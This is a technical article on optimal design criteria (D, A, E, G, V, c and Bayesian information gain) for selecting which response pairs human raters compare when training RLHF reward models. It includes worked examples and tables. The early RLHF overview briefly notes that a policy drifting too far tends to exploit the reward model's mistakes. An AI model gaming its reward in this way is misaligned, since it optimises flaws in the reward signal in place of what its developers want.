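# Optimal Design Criteria for Choosing the Comparisons Human Raters See

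## How a comparison informs a reward model

Optimal design is the branch of statistics for choosing which measurements to make when each one takes money or time. Chemists use it to decide which temperatures to run a reaction at, and psychologists use it to decide which questions belong in a test. Researchers have recently applied it to comparisons in which a person reads two responses from a language model and says which is better. AI developers buy these judgements in large numbers to train a reward model, a program that gives any response a score. They can't afford to have raters compare every pair of responses a language model could produce, so someone must choose which pairs raters see. A design criterion assigns a number to each possible selection of pairs, and the designer takes the selection with the best number.

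### From answers to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers written by people. They then show raters two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the raters' choices. Last, they adjust the language model so that responses the reward model scores highly become more likely. Researchers call the language model at this stage a policy, meaning a distribution over possible responses. Training raises the policy's expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. The penalty is there because a policy that drifts too far tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

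A program can compute the reward for some tasks by checking a sum or running code against tests. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that most tasks can't be checked this way, so developers must build the reward from human data. People could in principle write an ideal answer to every prompt, but Liu and colleagues note that they find it much easier to compare two candidate answers.

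The reward model is usually adapted from a language model. In the standard construction, which Lambert (2025) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developer adds a linear layer that converts the network's final internal state into a single number, then trains the whole model on pairs so that the winner's number exceeds the loser's. Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, usually through direct preference optimisation. This method relies on the same probability model of the rater, so the choice of pairs matters there too.

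### What an answer costs

Responses are cheap to generate compared with human labels. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) found that generating a conversation with two candidate responses and having a second AI model label the pair cost about one cent for a helpfulness task and two cents for summarisation. They divided a crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 by the size of the dataset it paid for and estimated that a human label cost $1.30 to $1.55, roughly 130 times the helpfulness figure. Lambert's figures for 2026 are similar at the low end, at a dollar or more per human preference, but run above $10 per prompt.

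Much of that spread comes from reading time. Evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) needed just under a minute per judgement. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) took 419 seconds on average just to choose between two long responses to a hard question. For AI-written research reports, the guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) suggest 10 to 15 minutes per pair and at least three annotators for each pair, so a majority verdict takes at least half an hour of annotator time. Expert time is more expensive. *JudgmentBench* (2026) values its annotators' time at $125 to $1,000 an hour and puts the cost of 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgements at $48,500, or about $16 each.

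AI labels may be the better purchase on a small budget. Banerjee and colleagues found that AI-labelled data matched or beat human data at every budget up to $1,000. When trained on $13,000 of human labels, two of their three base models overtook the AI-labelled versions on helpfulness, but none did on summarisation. These results rely on an AI judge, though it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels have little noise but more systematic bias. He also reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

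Given the price gap, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes generating many more responses than usual and sending raters only selected pairs. Ten responses to one prompt make 45 possible comparisons, so a few thousand prompts make well over a hundred thousand. The budget might cover one in fifty of them.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To say which of those comparisons is worth buying, a designer needs a model of how raters answer. Nearly all of this literature uses one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each response a positive strength, and let the first beat the second with probability equal to its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as exp(reward) and dividing through gives

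p = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)),

where the gap is the first response's reward minus the second's. A gap of zero means even odds. A gap of 1 gives the first response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap counts: adding ten points to every reward would change no probability, so comparisons can never fix the absolute level of a reward.

The original model estimates one strength for each competitor, which suits a chess league. It does not suit a language model, which will go on to produce responses that no rater has seen. Reward modelling therefore uses a regression version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. Collect the weights in a vector θ, and let x be the feature difference, the first response's features minus the second's. Then

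gap = x·θ,

and fitting the reward model becomes logistic regression on feature differences, with no intercept. In a real reward model the features are the thousands of numbers in the network's final internal state (4,096 of them for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA), and θ holds the weights of the last layer. Treating the layers beneath as fixed is a simplification, and most of the theory depends on it.

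Raters may not behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. When CH-Wang and colleagues had all four of their annotators judge the same 100 items, agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Bradley–Terry allows the lower-scored response to win sometimes, but it assumes that the probability of this depends only on the gap between the scores, not on differences between raters. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating the model as a local approximation to a more complicated process.

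### The information in one answer

Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity. It is defined as how sharply the log-likelihood curves, on average, around the true value. When the peak is sharp, even slightly wrong parameter values fit the observation noticeably worse. For one comparison, let y be 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses.

- The log-likelihood of the answer is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).
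- The slope of p with respect to the gap is p(1 − p), so the gradient with respect to θ simplifies to (y − p)x.
- Differentiating again gives −p(1 − p)xxᵀ, where xxᵀ is the matrix that holds every product of two entries of x.

Changing the sign gives the information in one answer:

I(x) = p(1 − p)xxᵀ.

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome and measures how uncertain the answer is. It peaks at 0.25 when the odds are even, falls to 0.09 when one response wins nine times in ten, and is about 0.01 when one wins 99 times in 100. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives the example of a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, where the result reveals little about how good either player is.

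The matrix xxᵀ measures how far apart the responses are, and along which features. Doubling the difference between two responses quadruples every entry. The matrix also confines the information to a single direction, so if two responses differ only in length, the rater's choice gives no information about the weight on helpfulness.

Information from separate answers adds up, and the sum over all the chosen comparisons is the information matrix. With enough answers, the inverse of this matrix approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. By the Cramér–Rao bound, the inverse is also a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator, which the course notes for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* state for the one-parameter case.

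### Four pairs

A small example shows how the two factors can conflict. Suppose responses have two features, helpfulness and length, measured in arbitrary units. The current guess, θ = (1, 0), is that raters care about helpfulness and are indifferent to length. The pool contains four comparisons.

| Pair | Feature difference x (helpfulness, length) | Predicted win rate of first response | p(1 − p) | Information about the feature that differs |
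|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0) | 52.5% | 0.249 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 88% | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 4 | (6, 0) | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 0.09 |

Pairs 1 and 3 are both predicted ties, and anyone who looked only at the win rates would treat them as interchangeable. They differ 400-fold in information. The responses in pair 1 are almost the same, so whichever the rater picks, the choice is close to a coin toss under any plausible θ. The responses in pair 3 are far apart in length. The tie there rests on the guess that length carries no weight, and the rater's answer tests that guess. To find out as much about helpfulness from pair 1 as one answer to pair 3 reveals about length, a developer would need some 400 answers, or about $520 at the lower of Banerjee and colleagues' prices. (The sum takes the two features' units as comparable. Measuring length on another scale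 would change the ratio.)

Pair 4 gives little information for the opposite reason. Its squared difference is nine times that of pair 2, but its outcome is so nearly certain that p(1 − p) is over forty times smaller, which makes the product about a fifth of pair 2's. For the helpfulness feature, the product is largest at a difference of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time.

The last column depends on θ through p. If raters actually gave length a weight of 1, pair 3 would have a gap of 2, and its information would be 0.42 instead of 1.0. Computing the information therefore requires θ, which is what the designer is trying to estimate. Designers usually substitute a provisional value for θ, called the plug-in guess.

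### Before and after an answer

Bayesian statistics represents that guess as a prior, a probability distribution over θ that expresses what the designer believes before seeing any answers. The posterior is the distribution after seeing them. With a normal prior and a normal approximation to the posterior, the posterior precision (the inverse of the covariance) equals the prior precision plus the information in the answers.

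With a prior centred on (1, 0) and a variance of 1 for each weight, one answer to pair 3 raises the precision of the length weight from 1 to 2, halving its variance. The estimate moves by about 0.5, up if the longer response wins and down if it loses. One answer to pair 1 cuts the variance of the helpfulness weight from 1 to 0.9975 and moves the estimate by about 0.05 either way. The second derivative doesn't depend on y, so a designer can calculate these variances before paying any raters, at least while the plug-in guess doesn't change.

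A designer who needs more than one label can choose a batch of pairs in advance or choose them one at a time, using each answer to correct the predicted win rates before picking the next pair. If the first few raters favour the longer response, those predictions shift and so does the ranking of the pool. Human labelling is seldom done one pair at a time because, as Han and colleagues observe, coordinating raters is costly and is simpler when the comparisons are ready beforehand. Lambert describes a typical contract of about six weeks with a delivery each week. That schedule leaves room for a compromise, which Shen and colleagues use: score the pool with the current reward model, send the best batch to raters, retrain, and repeat.

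A designer needs to score a batch as a whole, because ranking pairs one by one would fill it with near copies of the top-ranked pair. Two answers to pair 3 give 2.0 units of information about length and none about helpfulness. One answer each to pairs 2 and 3 gives 1.0 unit about length and 0.42 about helpfulness. Neither information matrix is larger than the other in every direction, so the designer needs a rule for trading information about one feature against information about another, which the classical criteria provide.

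### What the reward model is for

The right trade-off depends on the purpose, and researchers pursue three. One is to estimate θ with small errors in every weight, which suits a developer who does not yet know where the reward model will be used.

Another goal is to predict accurately which response people would prefer. The variance of the predicted gap for a new comparison x is xᵀΣx, where Σ is the posterior covariance, so an error in a feature's weight matters only to the extent that future responses differ in that feature. If future responses will all be about the same length, the answer to pair 3 improves the parameter estimates but barely improves the predictions.

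Han and colleagues argue for judging a selection of comparisons by the final policy. Reward model errors of the same size can affect that policy very differently. If the reward model sets the helpfulness weight at 1.3 when the true weight is 1, training still pushes the policy towards more helpful responses, but harder, as though the penalty for drifting were weaker. A length weight of 0.3 when the true weight is 0 is an equally large error, but it would reward the policy for padding.

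## Classical criteria and what each would choose

Statisticians devised the classical criteria for two of these purposes, estimating the weights and predicting preferences. Each criterion reduces a design to one number. The design itself is a list of shares. If a share sᵢ of the labels goes to comparison i, the information matrix per label is

M = Σ sᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

and with N labels the covariance of the estimated weights is roughly M⁻¹/N. A large share for one comparison means that many raters judge it or, in a big pool, that raters judge many comparisons with nearly the same feature difference.

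| Criterion | Number to minimise | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| D (determinant) | det(M⁻¹) | Volume of the confidence ellipsoid |
| A (average) | trace(M⁻¹) | Average variance of the weights |
| E (eigenvalue) | largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹ | Variance in the worst-known direction |
| G (global) | largest xᵀM⁻¹x on a list of comparisons | Variance of the worst prediction |
| V (variance) | average xᵀM⁻¹x on that list | Average variance of the predictions |
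| c | cᵀM⁻¹c | Variance of one chosen quantity, cᵀθ |

After labelling, the values of θ that remain plausible form an ellipsoid around the estimate (an ellipse when there are two weights). It is long in directions where the labels carried little information. D-optimality minimises the volume, which is proportional to the product of the axis lengths, so halving any axis, short or long, halves the volume. A-optimality minimises the sum of the squared axis lengths, so halving a long axis reduces the sum more than halving a short one. E-optimality minimises only the longest axis.

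G- and V-optimality require the designer to list the comparisons whose reward gaps will be predicted. The list need not match the pool, since a developer may care about responses that no rater will see. The variance of the predicted reward gap for each listed comparison is xᵀM⁻¹x divided by N. G-optimality minimizes the largest of these variances, and V-optimality minimizes their average. V-optimality is sometimes called I-optimality, for "integrated", when the average runs over a continuous region. c-optimality minimizes the variance of a single quantity, which the designer specifies with the vector c. Setting c = (1, 0) selects the helpfulness weight in the earlier example, and setting c to a comparison's feature difference selects its predicted reward gap.

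### The four pairs again

Pairs 1, 2 and 4 in that example give information only about the helpfulness weight. Pair 2 gives the most, at 0.42 units per label, so pairs 1 and 4 get no labels under any criterion. Only pair 3 gives information about length, at 1.0 unit per label. If a is the share of labels that goes to pair 2, M is diagonal with entries 0.42a and 1 − a, and the designer only has to choose a.

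- **D:** maximise 0.42a(1 − a). The 0.42 is a constant factor and drops out, leaving a = 0.5.
- **A:** minimise 1/(0.42a) + 1/(1 − a). The best shares are in the ratio 1/√0.42 to 1, or 1.54 to 1, which gives 61/39.
- **E:** make the smaller of 0.42a and 1 − a as large as possible. They are equal at a = 1/1.42, which gives 70/30.
- **V, averaged over the four pairs:** the squared helpfulness differences add up to 0.01 + 4 + 36 = 40.01 and the squared length differences to 4. Minimising 40.01/(0.42a) + 4/(1 − a) gives 83/17.
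- **G, over the same pairs:** the worst prediction is either pair 4, with variance 36/(0.42a), or pair 3, with 4/(1 − a). They are equal at 96/4.
- **c, for the helpfulness weight:** minimise 1/(0.42a), which gives pair 2 everything.

The next table shows the results expected from 100 labels. Its last column uses D-efficiency, which *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (Atkinson and Woods, 2015) defines as the ratio of a design's determinant to the best possible determinant, raised to the power 1/k for k weights. A design with 50% D-efficiency needs twice as many labels as the D-optimal design for the same precision.

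| Criterion | Pair 2 / pair 3 | Standard error, helpfulness weight | Standard error, length weight | D-efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50/50 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 100% |
| A | 61/39 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 98% |
| E | 70/30 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 91% |
| V | 83/17 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 75% |
| G | 96/4 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 41% |
| c | 100/0 | 0.15 | no estimate | 0% |

The choice among D, A and E matters less than you might expect from their splits. Moving from 50/50 to 61/39 lowers the summed variance of the two weights by about 4%. Choosing V or G instead matters more because the list of comparisons to predict includes pair 4, which gets no labels under either criterion. Its responses differ by 6 units of helpfulness, so any error in the helpfulness weight is multiplied by six in the predicted gap. If the designer takes pair 4 off the list, V gives the same split as A (61/39) and G gives the same split as E (70/30).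 A developer who uses a prediction criterion should therefore think as carefully about that list as about the choice between V and G.

### The equivalence theorem

G is the oldest of these criteria. In Smith (1918), *On the Standard Deviations of Adjusted and Interpolated Values*, Kirstine Smith, a Danish statistician working in London, looked for where along a range to take measurements so that the largest standard deviation of a fitted polynomial curve would be as small as possible. She solved the problem for polynomials up to the sixth degree. For a straight line, the answer is to take half the measurements at each end of the range. According to Lohr, in *Kirstine Smith, Statistical Pioneer*, the paper went largely unnoticed for 40 years.

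Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz then proved that Smith's criterion and the determinant lead to the same design. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, assume that every observation has the same error variance. M is then Σ sᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, with no p in it. Write d(x) for xᵀM⁻¹x and let k be the number of weights. The theorem says that three statements about a design are equivalent:

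- it maximises det(M);
- it minimises the largest d(x) over the pool;
- its largest d(x) is exactly k.

Averaging d(x) over the design, with each comparison weighted by its share, gives trace(M⁻¹M), the trace of the identity matrix, which is k. This is true of every design, so the largest d(x) can never be below k. Smith had used the same averaging argument for polynomials.

Moving a small share of the budget proportionally from all the current comparisons to one comparison x changes the logarithm of det(M) at the rate d(x) − k. If the design is D-optimal, no such move can raise the determinant, so no d(x) exceeds k. The largest d(x) is then as small as possible, which makes the design G-optimal.

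Conversely, every G-optimal design is also D-optimal. A D-optimal design brings the largest d(x) down to k, so every G-optimal design must do so too, and no small change to such a design raises the determinant. Because the log-determinant is concave, it has no separate local peaks, so a design that no small change improves is the best one overall.

This lets the designer check a proposed design by computing d(x) across the pool, without comparing the design with every alternative. If any value is above k, the design is not D-optimal, and the comparison with the largest value should get more labels. Kiefer and Wolfowitz also note that when a D-optimal design uses exactly k comparisons, each gets an equal share of the labels, which is why D gives 50/50 with two features. Kiefer later derived similar conditions for other criteria, including E, in *General Equivalence Theory for Optimum Designs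 (Approximate Theory)*.

Optimal designs also tend to use few distinct comparisons. For k features, Atkinson and Woods put the usual maximum at k(k + 1)/2 and observe that k are often enough. The maximum is three for two features and 8.4 million for the 4,096 features of a 7-billion-parameter model, so in practice the budget determines how many pairs raters see.

### Why D and G part

Comparisons don't satisfy the constant-variance assumption, because the information in an answer depends on p(1 − p). The theorem still applies once the designer multiplies each feature difference by √(p(1 − p)), which turns M back into a plain sum of products. The quantity to check then becomes

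p(1 − p) xᵀM⁻¹x.

Atkinson and Woods state the D-optimality condition in this weighted form.

If a developer spread the budget evenly over all four pairs, the weighted variances would be 0.02, 3.29, 4.00 and 0.69 for pairs 1 to 4. They average 2, as they must, but the values for pairs 2 and 3 exceed 2, so the design is not D-optimal and needs more labels on those pairs. Its D-efficiency is 55%, so matching the optimal design would take 81% more labels. Splitting the budget evenly between pairs 2 and 3 gives values of 0.01, 2, 2 and 0.42. None exceeds 2, which proves that no other design has a larger determinant.

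Without the weights, the variances at 50/50 are 0.05, 19, 8 and 171. A designer minimizing the largest variance would move labels to pair 2 to reduce the 171 for pair 4, stopping only at 96/4. The averaging argument fails here because the unweighted average changes with the design. Smith had the same problem when she let the measurement error vary along the range. She could no longer use her method, and she found that the curve's worst points under the best design were not always where the measurements were taken, as is the case with pair 4. Wong (1995), in *On the equivalence of D and G-optimal designs in heteroscedastic models*, showed that when error variances are unequal, D and G agree only under very stringent conditions.

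The unweighted version is poorly suited to predicting what raters will choose. With 100 labels split evenly, the predicted gap for pair 4 is 6 with a standard error of 1.3. If the true gap were one standard error lower, the better response would still win 99% of the time. The G split reduces the standard error for pair 4 to 0.95 but raises the one for pair 3 from 0.28 to 0.95, which widens the one-standard-error range for pair 3's win rate from 43–57% to 28–72%. The unweighted version makes more sense if the size of the reward matters in itself, as it can when the reward is used to train a policy.

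A designer who cares about win rates can apply G to them directly. The win rate changes by about p(1 − p) per unit of gap, so its variance is approximately [p(1 − p)]²xᵀM⁻¹x. Minimising the largest of these variances gives 30/70, and minimising their average gives 40/60. Most of the budget now goes to pair 3, because predictions close to even odds are the most sensitive to errors in the gap. "G-optimal" can mean 96/4, 50/50 or 30/70 for the same four pairs, depending on what the designer counts as a prediction.

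### Changing the units

Some of these splits depend on the units of the features. Suppose length in the example is in hundreds of words, so the responses in pair 3 differ by 200 words. If length is measured in tens of words instead, the difference becomes 20 and each label gives 100 units of information about the length weight. If it is measured in thousands of words, the difference becomes 0.2 and each label gives 0.01 units, even though the responses and raters are the same.

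| Unit of length | D | A | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens of words | 50/50 | 94/6 | 99.6/0.4 |
| Hundreds of words | 50/50 | 61/39 | 70/30 |
| Thousands of words | 50/50 | 13/87 | 2/98 |

A change of units doesn't affect the split under D, because it multiplies the determinant of every design by the same constant. The splits under G and V don't change either, because x and M change together and the scale cancels out of xᵀM⁻¹x. The split under c also stays the same as long as the vector c still describes the same quantity. The splits under A and E do change, because these criteria add or compare the variances of weights that have different units.

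Kessels (2006), in *Optimal Designs for the Measurement of Consumer Preferences*, says that G and V also depend on how the features are coded. Coding doesn't affect either criterion for a fixed θ, but it can if the designer averages over a prior and recodes the features without recoding the prior to match.

Units matter more for language models than for chemistry, where someone who chooses A-optimality can at least defend the choice of degrees and grams. The features of a reward model are coordinates of a network's internal state and have no natural unit. An engineer could double one coordinate, halve its weight, and leave every reward unchanged. If a coordinate varies very little across responses, its weight is hard to estimate, so an A- or E-optimal design would assign labels to it even if it hardly affects any reward. One remedy is to rescale the features so that the average of xxᵀ over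 the comparisons to be predicted is the identity matrix. A-optimality then gives the same design as V-optimality, which is 83/17 in the example.

D-optimality loses some of its immunity in practice. A selection of fewer than 4,096 comparisons can't determine 4,096 weights, so its determinant is zero and D can't rank it against any other selection of that size. Designers get round this by adding the precision of a prior to M. In the Stanford course notes, the gain in the log-determinant from one more label is

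log(1 + p(1 − p) xᵀΣx),

where Σ is the current covariance. With a prior variance of 1 for each weight and length in hundreds of words, a designer who always buys the label with the largest gain would buy pair 3 twice and then alternate between pairs 2 and 3. If the designer switched to thousands of words but left the prior variance at 1, the first 98 labels would all go to pair 2. The new prior amounts to a belief that length has very little effect on reward, although the designer may have meant only to change the units.

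### Optimal only at a guess

All these splits assume that θ is (1, 0). If raters reported the reward gap on a numerical scale, with constant error variance, M would not contain θ and the designer could find the best design before collecting any data. The D-optimal design would then divide the comparisons equally between pairs 3 and 4, the pairs with the largest difference in each feature. With yes-or-no answers, M depends on θ because p does.

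Chernoff (1953), in *Locally Optimal Designs for Estimating Parameters*, dealt with this by finding the best design at a plug-in guess of the parameters, which statisticians call a locally optimal design. When only one parameter is of interest, his criterion is c-optimality, which minimises the variance of that parameter's estimate.

A different guess for the weights can change how the budget is split or which pairs are chosen. If the guess for the length weight is 1 instead of 0, pairs 2 and 3 are equally informative, and the D-, A- and E-optimal designs all split the budget equally between them. If the guess for the helpfulness weight is 0.3 instead of 1, the outcome of pair 4 is no longer nearly certain. The better response would win about 86% of the time, and each label would give 4.4 units of information, compared with 0.9 for pair 2. The D-optimal design would then spend half the budget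 on pair 4 and nothing on pair 2.

Atkinson and Woods show the same thing in a trial with a single dose, where the probability of success follows a logistic curve with an intercept and a slope. At a slope of 1, the D-optimal doses are 1.54 units either side of the midpoint. They move out to 3.09 if the slope is 0.5 and in to 0.77 if it is 2. The success probabilities at those doses are always about 18% and 82%, so the designer knows which probabilities to aim for but not which doses will produce them. As a general guide, Atkinson and Woods suggest that success probabilities in an informative experiment should lie between 15% and 85%. That guide comes from models with an intercept, which a comparison lacks, so it doesn't conflict with the 92% win rate at which information about helpfulness peaks in the example. *Locally optimal designs for generalized linear models* (2019) remarks that earlier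 work had not carefully considered models without an intercept.

A designer with no good guess at the weights can set them all to zero. Every comparison is then a predicted tie, so p(1 − p) is always 0.25 and the calculation reduces to the one for numerical answers. Atkinson and Woods note that this works well when the true effects are small. In the four-pair example, it would assign half the comparisons to pair 4, which at θ = (1, 0) gives only about a fifth as much information as pair 2.

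In *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues reviewed 25 years of proposals for handling the design's dependence on unknown parameters and judged the general problem "largely unresolved". Statisticians are still working on it, as in *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty* (2026). The main alternatives to a single fixed guess of the parameters are to average the criterion over a prior, update the guess between batches, or choose the design with the best worst case over a range of guesses.

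### Comparisons of criteria in choice experiments

Market researchers faced the same problem before AI developers did. In a choice experiment, they show people two or more products, described by features such as price and size, and ask which one they would buy. They usually analyze the answers with a multinomial logit model, which reduces to the regression form of Bradley–Terry when there are two products. Ferrini and Scarpa observe that D-optimality has dominated the design of these experiments, although G- and V-optimality suit researchers who want to predict choices.

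Kessels compared the four criteria in work published with Peter Goos and Martina Vandebroek in 2006. The products had three attributes, two with three levels and one with two, which gives 18 possible products, 153 possible pairs and five weights to estimate. For each criterion, she searched for the best set of 12 pairs, averaging the criterion over 1,000 values of θ drawn from a prior. She based G and V on predicted choice probabilities rather than on gaps. She then scored each design on the other three criteria.

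| Design | D-efficiency | A-efficiency | G-efficiency | V-efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | 100% | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| A-optimal | 91% | 100% | 86% | 88% |
| G-optimal | 89% | 92% | 100% | 96% |
| V-optimal | 93% | 87% | 99.7% | 100% |

The D-optimal design lost at most 6% on any other criterion. When people chose among three products instead of two, its lowest score was 81%, on the G criterion.

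Kessels also ran simulations, generating 1,000 sets of answers from 50 respondents for each of 50 possible true values of θ and measuring the errors. The V-optimal design predicted choice probabilities best for 60% of the true values, against 18% for D, 16% for G and 6% for A, but the margins were small. No criterion stood out for estimating the weights themselves, and the median errors were about equal.

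It's surprising that A did no better at estimation, since it minimises the variance of the estimates. A small worked example in the thesis suggests a reason. For one design and three draws from the prior, the A values were 4, 487 and 18, so a single draw almost completely determined the average. The D values for the same draws ranged only from 1 to 5.6. When some plausible values of θ make the answers nearly certain, minimising the average of A over the prior mostly means choosing a design that keeps the variance down at those values.

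Kessels and her co-authors recommended staying with D, largely because of computing time. One run of the search took five minutes for D or A and two and a half hours for G or V, and they used 200 runs for each design. That argument is weaker now, at least for V. For a given θ, the average of xᵀM⁻¹x over a list of comparisons equals trace(M⁻¹S), where S is the average of xxᵀ over the list, which a designer needs to compute only once. G has no such shortcut, because the worst-predicted comparison can change whenever the design does. *Generating and assessing exact G-optimal designs* (2010) also found that G-optimal designs for industrial experiments predicted less precisely than I-optimal ones over the vast majority of the region.

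The close agreement in the table may not hold for reward models. All 18 products were built from the same few attribute levels, so the pool contained nothing as extreme as pair 4, and the criteria can diverge less with five weights than with thousands. The D-optimal design's small losses are good evidence for D in a pool of that kind, but the choice of criterion may still matter when response pairs vary enormously in how much they differ.

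Kessels also tested a design made of near ties, the pairs whose answers were hardest to predict, because some earlier work had advised researchers to offer products that people find equally attractive. The design could not estimate all five weights at first, so she replaced some of the pairs. The revised design had efficiencies of 38% on D, 18% on A, 15% on V and 8.5% on G. A design made of the most predictable pairs had a D-efficiency of only 0.4%. With the unpredictability of the near-tie design's answers set at 100%, the four optimal designs scored between 67% and 77%.

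## Bayesian criteria and their cheaper substitutes

Classical designers start with the information matrix and look for a sensible way to reduce it to one number. Bayesian designers first decide what the data are for, then work out how much each possible answer would help and choose the comparison whose answer would help most on average. The average covers every θ the prior allows, so the calculation needs no plug-in guess for θ.

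### The value of an answer

In 1995 Chaloner and Verdinelli, in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, reviewed the approach and described an experiment as the first half of a decision. The second half comes once the data are in. For a single comparison x their formula reduces to

U(x) = Σ P(y) · max E[u(d, θ) | y].

The sum runs over the two possible answers y, and the maximum runs over the decisions d that the developer could take afterwards. The utility u(d, θ) is how good decision d would be if θ were the truth. To evaluate the expression, the developer supposes that the rater has picked the first response, updates the prior, and finds the expected utility of the best decision under the posterior. The developer then does the same for the other answer and adds the two results, weighting each by the probability of that answer. If some pairs cost more to label than others, the developer also subtracts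 the price.

Several of the classical criteria are special cases of maximizing expected utility. Chaloner and Verdinelli show that, in a linear model with normal errors, A-optimality follows from wanting to estimate every weight with small squared error. Squared error in a single combination cᵀθ gives c-optimality, and squared error averaged over a list of predictions gives V-optimality. They could find no utility function that yields E- or G-optimality, which guard against a worst case, whereas expected utility is an average.

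Someone has to write down the utility function u, which is hard because scientists seldom have a clear idea of their own, as Bernardo (1979) observes in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*. Dennis Lindley had offered a way around this in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). He proposed scoring an experiment by the information it yields, for cases where the object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". A developer collecting comparisons for a reward model is in much the same position if they don't yet know everything the model will be used for.

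### Expected information gain

Lindley measured information with Shannon's entropy. For a yes-or-no answer with probability p, the entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit at even odds, 0.53 bits at 88% and about 0.02 bits at 99.8%. For θ, which varies continuously, the entropy H(θ) is the average of minus the log of its density, so a spread-out distribution has more of it than a concentrated one. The expected information gain of a comparison is the amount by which its answer should reduce the entropy of θ:

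gain = H(θ) − average over y of H(θ | y).

The same quantity has a second form that is much easier to compute. Bayes' rule says that p(θ | y)/p(θ) = p(y | θ)/p(y). Take logarithms of both sides and average over all combinations of θ and y. The left side becomes the fall in the entropy of θ, and the right side becomes

gain = H(y) − average over θ of H(y | θ).

H(y) is the designer's current uncertainty about the answer. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain if the designer knew θ exactly, which comes entirely from the rater's inconsistency. A comparison scores well if the designer can't predict the answer now but could predict it confidently given any plausible θ. This requires the plausible values of θ to disagree about the answer, which is why Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, named this form Bayesian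 active learning by disagreement, or BALD.

The first form needs a new posterior for each possible answer to each candidate, so a pool of 100,000 pairs would take 200,000 posteriors, while the second needs only the posterior the designer already has. The designer draws a thousand values of θ from it, computes a pair's win rate under each, and subtracts the average entropy of these win rates from the entropy of their average. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) explains that this works because the answer can take only a few values. Experiments with continuous outcomes usually require one simulation nested inside another, and the computation this takes has long kept people from using Bayesian design.

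Approximating the posterior accurately matters more than computing the entropies exactly. Houlsby and colleagues derived a formula for the information gain that replaces sampling, and used a cancer dataset to measure how far the question it chose fell short of the best one available. The formula itself lost 0.16% of the achievable gain. Approximating the posterior by a normal distribution lost about 7.5% with expectation propagation and about 42% with the simpler Laplace approximation, which fits the normal curve at the posterior's peak.

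### When the gain is a determinant

Suppose raters reported the reward gap on a numerical scale, with normal errors of variance s². The posterior would then be normal too, and the entropy of a normal distribution is a constant plus half the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance. If Σ is the covariance before the answer and Σ′ the covariance after it,

gain = ½ log₂(det Σ / det Σ′) = ½ log₂(1 + xᵀΣx / s²).

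Σ′ depends on which pair the rater saw but not on the rater's answer, so the gain doesn't need to be averaged over possible answers. Maximising the gain means maximising the determinant of the posterior precision, which is D-optimality with the prior's precision added to the information matrix. Chaloner and Verdinelli call this Bayes D-optimality. The more data the designer plans to collect, the less the prior matters and the closer the design gets to the classical D-optimal design.

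With yes-or-no answers, the usual shortcut replaces 1/s² with p(1 − p). That gives half the gain in log-determinant that the Stanford course notes use, but it is no longer exact, because the posterior isn't normal and its spread depends on the answer. The factor p(1 − p) also varies with θ, so evaluating it at a plug-in guess means computing the answer's reliability as though θ were already known. Chaloner and Verdinelli point out that classical designs for nonlinear models correspond to a prior with all its weight on one point.

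The determinant formula can also overstate the value of a comparison. H(y) is at most 1 bit, so no answer can be worth more than 1 bit, but the formula has no upper limit. Suppose two responses differ only in length, by 6 units, and the prior is the one from the earlier example (normal, centred on (1, 0), with variance 1 for each weight). The determinant formula gives 1.66 bits, which is impossible, while averaging over the prior gives 0.70 bits.

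The table shows the same calculation for the original four pairs, done by numerical integration over that prior. All quantities except the win rate are in bits.

| Pair | Feature difference | Average win rate | H(y) | Average H(y given θ) | Gain | Determinant formula at θ = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0) | 52.5% | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 77.5% | 0.769 | 0.514 | 0.255 | 0.253 |
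| 3 | (0, 2) | 50% | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 4 | (6, 0) | 83.1% | 0.656 | 0.191 | 0.465 | 0.061 |

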